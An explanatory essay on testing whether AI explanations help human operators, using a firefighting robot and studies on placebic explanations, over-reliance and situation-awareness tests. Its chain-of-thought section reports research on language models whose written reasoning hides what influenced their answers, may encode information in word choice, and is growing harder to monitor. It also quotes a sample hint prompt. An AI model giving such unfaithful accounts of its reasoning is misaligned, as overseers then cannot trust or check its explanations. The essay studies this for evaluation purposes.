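An explanation can mislead an operator by persuading her to accept wrong advice, or by giving her a false reason for what the system did. Suppose a robot searching a burning building reports "Turning back because of debris in the corridor". The robot may have mistaken a shadow for debris, in which case the report gives the robot's real reason for a bad decision. Or there may be debris in the corridor, but the robot turned back for some other reason. The operator can catch the robot's mistake by looking at the corridor, but she can't catch the false reason during the fire, because that requires comparing the explanation with the workings of the software.

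### Reasons that persuade without informing

People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. Researchers call such reasons "placebic", after the placebo. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. For small favours, this worked about as well as a real reason. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises this research as showing that people notice when a reason is missing, but may be satisfied by an empty one unless something prompts them to look at it closely.

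Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a prototype that gave nutrition advice. Thirty people received no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and they reported about as much trust with the empty explanation as with the real one. The study was small and measured reported trust, not whether people followed bad advice. The National Academies committee cites it when warning that explanations can lead to over-reliance even when they contain no meaningful information. A robot that displays "chosen because it has the highest score" could have this effect.

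Informative explanations can also mislead by being too persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title. People who know little about a subject seem to be at greater risk, since *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which plausible advice led them to trust incorrect information. A firefighter who knows fires well may still know very little about how a thermal camera goes wrong.

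### How accuracy can hide over-reliance

Over-reliance is easy to miss because it does not always reduce the number of correct decisions. Suppose a system gives fire crews 120 pieces of advice, and 100 of them are right. A crew decides correctly if it accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90 | 96 |
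| Right advice rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 104 | 104 |

The crews make 104 correct decisions with or without explanations, but with explanations they accept 60% of the wrong advice instead of 30%. They become more willing to accept any advice, good or bad, and the six extra pieces of good advice they accept offset the six extra errors.

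Whether the explanations help overall depends on how serious each kind of error is. If rejecting good advice wastes one minute and accepting bad advice wastes ten, the crews lose 70 minutes without explanations and 124 with them. If those times were swapped, the explanations would save the crews time.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed answers. In the comparison of AI advice with and without explanations, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. That would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

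Even this estimate may be too high. Among studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.28 among those with a high risk. Advice with explanations raised accuracy by 0.52 compared with no AI help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations. No type of explanation did reliably better than another. Counterfactual explanations, which looked promising in the 286-person comparison of six kinds, had an average effect of about zero.

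Haag measured only accuracy. An average near zero could mean that explanations make no difference, or that they prevent and cause errors in similar numbers, as in the table. Haag also left out studies in which explanations came after the task, so the result is weak evidence about debriefings.

### Making it easier to check

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people over-rely when checking the system isn't worth the effort, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied. An explanation was most useful when following it took much less work than solving the maze.

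By this account, a robot that reports debris should also show a picture of it. The operator can check the picture in a second, but she can only decide whether to believe "obstacle score 0.83". Explanations often fail to help in experiments, perhaps because many are lists of features, which give people nothing to check.

A more recent experiment found that the same explanations can both help and harm. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, had 200 people classify prices with the help of an AI system, which explained its advice to some of them. The explanations directly reduced the number of times that consulting the system did harm. But they also made the system seem more competent and led people to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both changes encouraged over-reliance.

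People may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that explanations were associated with gains from working together when participants also received feedback on outcomes. Other differences between the studies might account for this, but the link is plausible because people can't learn which explanations to distrust without finding out how their decisions turned out. Fire crews often don't get that feedback. If a crew skips a room because of a robot's bad explanation and the room is empty, nothing alerts them to the bad reasoning.

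Explanations can also lower trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. The paper suggests the explanations may have been too long or complex. Because the system deserved to be trusted, they pushed people towards disuse rather than over-reliance.

### A reason that fits but isn't the cause

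A faithful explanation, one that gives the real cause, could still mislead the operator in all the ways described so far. An unfaithful explanation, especially a post hoc one, can still match every output anyone has seen.

Suppose a robot has learned from practice fires which rooms to avoid. The hot rooms in those fires were also dark with smoke, and the robot actually learned to avoid the dark. A second program then looks for a simple rule that matches the robot's choices and finds "avoids hot rooms".

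| Room | Temperature | Light | What the rule predicts | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice room 1 | Hot | Dark | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Practice room 2 | Cool | Bright | Enters | Enters |
| Cellar | Cool | Dark | Enters | Avoids it |
| Room with a skylight | Hot | Bright | Avoids it | Enters |

The operator could watch the robot at practice fires for a year and find nothing wrong with the explanation. At a real fire, she would expect the robot to search the cellar and stay out of the hot room with the skylight. Instead, it would skip the cellar and enter the hot room, where it might be destroyed. More practice fires of the same kind would make her more confident in the wrong rule. To find the real cause, somebody has to test heat and darkness separately, for instance by sending the robot into a cool, dark room.

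### Does a language model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give fluent reasons for their answers. Many now write out a "chain of thought" before answering, which looks like the kind of explanation an operator wants. But the model generates this text too, and it may not describe how the model reached the answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argued that a model's account of its own output is not an explanation at all, and that it gives users false confidence. The paper relied more on argument than on measurement, but researchers have since done a good deal of measuring.

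*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that the mechanisms that produce a model's answer are hard to read directly, so researchers often add a possible influence to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. They take a question that the model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. One hint listed in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) is "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C."

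If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer. *CRoS* (2026) calculates the faithfulness score as the share of these changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If a model switches to the hinted answer 40 times and acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those cases, it scores 25%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations each time it receives the same question, so a single run proves little.

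Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a well-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an operator can't conclude that an explanation is true just because it looks thorough.

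Both models are now old. Young tested 12 downloadable models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 multiple-choice questions. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 40% to 90%, and a newer DeepSeek model scored highest, so written reasoning need not be as unfaithful as the 2025 figures suggest. The scores are approximate, though, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave Young results up to 13 percentage points apart.

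Whether an explanation misleads also depends on which text the operator reads. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave most things out. In either case, an operator who reads only the answer will usually miss what influenced it.

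### When the cause comes from somewhere else

Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but a system in use gets much of its information from sensors, databases and other software. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 models for opinions, for example on a county vote about resettling refugees, and included cues about the user's preferences. Some cues were in the user's message, and others came through a software tool that the model had apparently used. Some stated the preference outright, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

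Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard than most hint tests. They counted only reasoning that included an explicit intention to fit the answer to the user's politics, because a model could mention those politics and then adopt them even if its reasoning never included a decision to do so.

All 15 models recorded a cue's influence less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the cue. The gap between tools and messages ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. An instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap for seven models, and widened it for four, in how often they followed cues without recording the influence. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they became worse at recording the influence of the user's message.

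These were questions of opinion, so the numbers may not apply to a model that plans routes for a robot. But the pattern is worrying for operators, because an operator already knows what she told the system. She needs the explanation to include what the system took from a sensor or a database, and the models left out that kind of information more often.

### Why one test isn't enough

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

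- **The model justifies an answer it has already settled on.** Researchers can detect this by planting hints.
- **The model needs to write something in order to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the computation.** Researchers can change or remove parts of the text and see whether the answers get worse as expected.
- **The model hides information in its choice of words.** Researchers can reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was doing work that no ordinary reader would notice.

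Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their models and found that none of the three companies reports a full set of these tests. A brigade that buys a system based on such a model therefore can't simply look up how faithful its explanations are.

Even reasoning that leaves nothing out may not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each written step and had them finish from there many times, to measure how the step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of a point. The two steps look equally important, but the first made no difference, while the second raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Other language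 models that read the text were also poor at picking out the steps that mattered. An operator skimming the reasoning would have no better way to tell which sentence to check.

The problem may be growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models (models at an early stage of training) can do more reasoning without writing it down. Even a careful operator can't read this unwritten reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening.

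### When is a simplification good enough?

An explanation can be useful even if it omits some things and gets others wrong, as Mueller and colleagues accepted. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turn a more careful version of this idea into a test. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

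They ask an observer to predict a model's answer to a new question, first without and then with the explanation it gave for a similar one. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. A negative score means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

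Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how the models decide, which counts against the view that models can't explain themselves at all.

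However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so that principle can't have determined its first answer.

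The observers were also language models, so we don't yet know whether these explanations would help people predict better. An average over ordinary cases can hide failures in unusual ones. The explanation "avoids hot rooms" would score very well at practice fires, where heat and darkness go together, but operators may need an explanation most when a fire is unlike those they trained on.

A simplification is therefore good enough if it would lead the operator to the same decisions as the full account in the situations she is likely to face. "Door 4 blocked" passes this test, though it leaves out how the robot recognises doors. If the robot is really avoiding dark rooms, "Avoids hot rooms" passes only in buildings where the dark rooms are exactly the hot ones. A tester should look for situations that separate the stated reason from other plausible causes, because a wrong explanation will look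 right in all the others. Engineers need more than a good simplification, because an engineer who believed "Avoids hot rooms" would try to repair the heat sensor.

### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the work on explaining loan refusals, thinks designers should avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people who rely on it don't know which.

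An interpretable model doesn't have this problem, because its explanation is the procedure that made the decision. Rudin also disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate. Simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on structured data whose features mean something to people, such as age or number of previous offences. This isn't true of every task, so Rudin advises trying an interpretable model before settling for an opaque one.

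The argument for interpretable models is strong for decisions like ranking destinations. The firefighting robot TEAMS ranks them with 22 rules, and a trained network would have to perform much better to justify losing a reliable explanation. The argument is weaker for recognising a person in a smoky camera image, where the inputs are thousands of pixels and nobody can write useful rules about them. An interpretable model can also be too large to follow, as Lipton warned.

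A designer can combine a learned detector that looks for victims with a set of rules that determines where the robot goes. The robot could then give a faithful explanation for choosing the kitchen, even if the detector had misidentified a coat as a person. Because the explanation is clear, it could persuade the operator to send someone in. She needs the camera image next to the explanation so that she can see the coat.

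## How can one test whether a system is explainable enough?

An AI system is explainable enough if its operators know what they need to know to make their decisions. To test this, an evaluator has to identify that knowledge, question operators about it while they use the system, and decide how many right answers are enough.

Suppose a fire brigade is buying a robot that recommends which room to search next. The operator can accept the recommendation or choose another room. The contract contains this requirement: "After the robot gives advice, operators shall correctly answer at least 80% of questions about what it is doing, why, and what it will do next."

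### From goals to questions

Testers can find out what operators need to know through goal-directed task analysis. They interview people who know the job well and then work through three steps:

1. List the operator's main goals and divide them into smaller ones.
2. For each smaller goal, list the decisions the operator has to make.
3. For each decision, list what she has to perceive, understand and project, which are Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

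*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) gives the example of an air traffic controller who has to prevent collisions. She needs to know where each aircraft is (level 1), what its planned course is and how the weather affects it (level 2), and whether its path will cross another's (level 3).

The robot operator's goal is to find everyone in the building, and her smaller goal is to send the robot where it is most useful. She therefore has to decide whether to accept the recommended room. The table shows some invented questions about what she needs to know to decide.

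| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what | Which room has the robot just recommended? | The storeroom |
| 2: why | What was the main reason? | It detected a sound there |
| 2: why not | Why didn't it recommend the nearer office? | A crew has already searched it |
| 3: what next | What will it do if the storeroom door is shut? | Go on to the kitchen |

Because the analysis starts from the decision rather than the display, it can reveal information that the display lacks. If crews say they need to know how long ago the robot detected the sound, that becomes a question even if the robot doesn't show the time. Operators will get it wrong until the supplier adds the time. Green and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis takes a lot of work, but they consider it crucial for fitting the questions to the operator and the system.

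### Freezing the simulation

Testers can then ask the questions using the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley proposed in 1988. The operator carries out a realistic task in a simulator. At a random moment, the testers freeze the simulation and blank the screens, so she has to answer from what she knows. They compare her answers with the simulator's record of that moment, score each one as right or wrong, and let her continue. Verhagen and colleagues used this technique to test what people knew about RescueBot.

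*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that the technique detects differences better when testers ask questions at random times than when they save them for the end. An operator who knows when a freeze is coming can also memorise the screen just before it. The questions should be relevant and clear, and their answers should be either right or wrong, as with "Which room did the robot recommend?" rather than "Was that a sensible choice?"

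Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and they suggest it as current best practice, though they also found concerns about its usability. This evidence doesn't guarantee that a brigade's own questions will be good, because SAGAT's questions depend on the situation. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* had to assess five SAGAT studies separately for that reason. The brigade should therefore try its questions on people who know the robot well and on people who have never seen it. If both groups score the same, the questions don't measure knowledge of the robot.

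The technique also has built-in problems. Testers cannot freeze a real fire, so in a live exercise they would have to ask their questions by radio while the work continues, which adds to the operator's workload. Because the screens are blank during a freeze, she gets no credit for knowing where to look up an answer. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* adds that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and that a question can direct people's attention. For example, an operator who has to state the battery level at the first freeze will probably watch the battery until the next one. Testers can reduce this effect by varying the questions.

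### Adapting the test to explanations

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, propose using both methods to evaluate explanations. The task analysis identifies what a person needs to know about the AI system's behaviour, and a test like SAGAT shows whether they know it. Their framework has three levels of explanation:

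- Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing.
- Level 2 covers why, and what this means for the system's goals.
- Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to do something else.

They illustrate this with a rover that searches another planet for water. An engineer monitors the rover's condition and a scientist monitors its research, so the two need partly different information and should get different questions. While the rover drives between two sites, testers might ask the engineer how much charge the battery has (level 1), how much power the rover needs to reach the next site (level 2), and whether it has enough to get there and do its work (level 3).

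The level 2 question is a weak test of an explanation, because the engineer could know the figure without knowing why the rover chose that site. The question "Why is the rover going to this site before the nearer one?" would fit Sanneman and Shah's own definition better.

Testers who ask operators why a system acted as it did should check the answers against the system's records, not against the explanation on the screen. Otherwise, if the system displays a false reason, operators who believe it will be marked correct. When a learned system has no record of its real reasons, its explanations must be tested for faithfulness before operators' answers can show much about whether they understand it.

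Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the freeze test in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. They had 48 people watch a player and a robot build a house together in Minecraft. The robot gave either no explanation, a short phrase about its current decision, or a diagram of the full decision tree it was following. Every two minutes, the viewers answered three multiple-choice questions at each level.

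Explanations made no clear difference at level 1, since viewers could already see what the robot was doing. Both kinds of explanation improved answers at level 2, but only the decision tree reliably improved them at level 3. A robot that explains nothing might therefore do well on a test of mostly level 1 questions. Guessing can also raise scores. If every question has four options, an operator who knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80% on average.

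### Does 85% meet the requirement?

The brigade tests 20 operators. It freezes the simulation four times for each operator and asks four questions each time, which gives 320 answers in total. Of these, 272 (85%) are right.

That is above 80%, but another 20 operators might have done worse, and the brigade wants to know about everyone who will use the robot. It can allow for this by requiring the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval to be at least 80%. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating such a limit, finds the lowest true success rate that is still compatible with the result. This is the rate p for which

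(0.85 − p) / √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96

Here n is the number of independent answers. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much results typically vary by chance. A result more than 1.96 standard errors above the true rate would be unusual.

With 320 independent answers and a true rate of 80%, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points. The observed 85% is 5 points higher, or about 2.2 standard errors, so a true rate of 80% is too low to fit the result. Solving the equation gives a lower limit of about 81%, so the robot passes.

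However, the answers aren't independent. An operator who has misunderstood how the robot treats heat may get several questions wrong for the same reason, so her 16 answers provide less information than single answers from 16 different people. The usual correction is

effective number = total answers / (1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how much more similar one operator's answers are to each other than to other operators' answers. At 0, all 320 answers count as independent. At 1, each operator gets everything right or everything wrong, so the effective number of answers is only 20. At 0.1, the effective number is 320 / (1 + 15 × 0.1), which is 128.

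| | Answers treated as independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of answers | 320 | 128 |
| Standard error if the true rate is 80% | 2.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Distance of 85% from 80% | 2.2 standard errors | 1.4 standard errors |
| Lower limit | About 81% | About 78% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The same answers can therefore pass or fail depending on how the brigade analyses them, so the contract should specify the method in advance. Any correlation above about 0.02 would turn this pass into a fail. The brigade has to estimate the correlation from the answers, and 20 people give only a rough estimate.

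The operators may know enough despite the failed test. Their true rate may well be 85%, but the test was too small to show that it is at least 80%. Asking the same 20 people more questions wouldn't solve this, because with a correlation of 0.1, each person provides at most as much information as 10 independent answers. Twenty people can therefore provide the equivalent of at most 200, and a score of 85% passes only with about 246. The brigade would need about 39 operators answering 16 questions each.

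The total can also hide a weakness. Suppose each freeze included one question about what the robot was doing, two about why, and one about what it would do next, with these results:

| Questions | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| Why | 120 of 160 | 75% |
| What next | 74 of 80 | 92.5% |

The operators fall short on the "why" questions, which test the robot's explanations most directly. The brigade could prevent this by requiring 80% for each kind of question, though it would then need enough answers of each kind.

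No calculation can show that 80% is the right pass mark. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2023) says that such thresholds "come from policy". It notes that a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome might get into trouble with a success rate below 90%, while a spinal surgeon with a 90% success rate would seem a miracle worker. The brigade should base its pass mark on the harm a wrong answer could cause. It may want a higher pass mark for a few critical questions, because an overall score of 85% would not be reassuring if most of the 48 wrong answers concerned a failed heat sensor.

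### What other measures miss

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. Hoffman and colleagues describe six things to measure. The table also shows what each measure can miss.

| Measure | How testers collect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Researchers who didn't build the system complete a checklist, for example on whether it gives enough detail | Whether operators understand it |
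| Satisfaction | Users rate how complete, useful and detailed they found it | Whether they understand as much as they think |
| Mental model | Users explain the system, draw a diagram or predict what it will do | Whether they can use this knowledge in time |
| Curiosity | Users tick their reasons for requesting an explanation | Whether the explanation answered their question |
| Trust | Users rate their confidence in the system | Whether the system deserves it |
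| Performance | Testers record speed, errors or completed tasks | Why the team did well or badly |

Satisfaction is easy to measure, but a satisfied user may not understand the system. A firefighter could strongly agree that she knows how the robot works and still be unable to explain any of its recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed, and that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Asking them to explain the system can correct this overestimate.

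A high trust score isn't necessarily good. One item on Hoffman and colleagues' scale is "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Users who agree raise the trust score, even though the statement is false for any robot that makes mistakes. Sanneman and Shah argue that explanations should match users' trust to what a system can do, not simply increase that trust.

Testers can measure appropriate reliance by giving operators both right and wrong advice and counting how often they accept each. They need both counts because an overall accuracy score can hide over-reliance. These counts are closer to what the brigade cares about than a trust rating is. But a good robot is rarely wrong, so testers have to plant bad advice, and operators who notice several errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Operators may also reject bad advice for reasons unrelated to the explanation,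 such as a colleague's radio call.

Team performance matters most, but it is a poor guide to understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or wrong understanding of it. Such people may struggle when conditions change. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Green and colleagues therefore advise against inferring awareness from performance alone.

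Good answers don't guarantee good performance either. In Paleja and colleagues' second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot themselves. The 17 more skilled players took longer when the robot explained itself. The other 13 finished sooner with the short phrases, but not with the decision tree, which had supported the best answers in the first experiment. Overall, participants still rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one that explained nothing. The brigade should therefore time its searches as well as ask its questions.

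### Who takes the test?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, firefighters might search a smoke-filled training building. This gives the strongest evidence but is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with those people give, so the brigade could also have an experienced colleague explain the robot's choices to the operators.

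In human-grounded evaluation, people without special expertise do a simpler task. They might read an explanation and predict the system's output, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. A supplier could test many wordings on students this way before taking up firefighters' time. Researchers can also ask people which of two explanations is better, but the answers may reflect the same false sense of understanding that satisfaction scores do.

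Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead calculate a substitute for explanation quality, such as the number of rules in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier tests with people have shown that the substitute works well. A firefighter may not understand even a short list of rules if they refer to "obstacle scores".

Researchers often don't test their explainability methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 mentioned evaluation with people in their titles or abstracts. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a test of the method on people.

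The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten papers with such tests, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, only one in five of which tested their methods with users.

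The tests that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students, even for systems meant for pilots or doctors. Some just asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously bad one. A supplier who says users tested its explanations may therefore mean only that a few students liked them.
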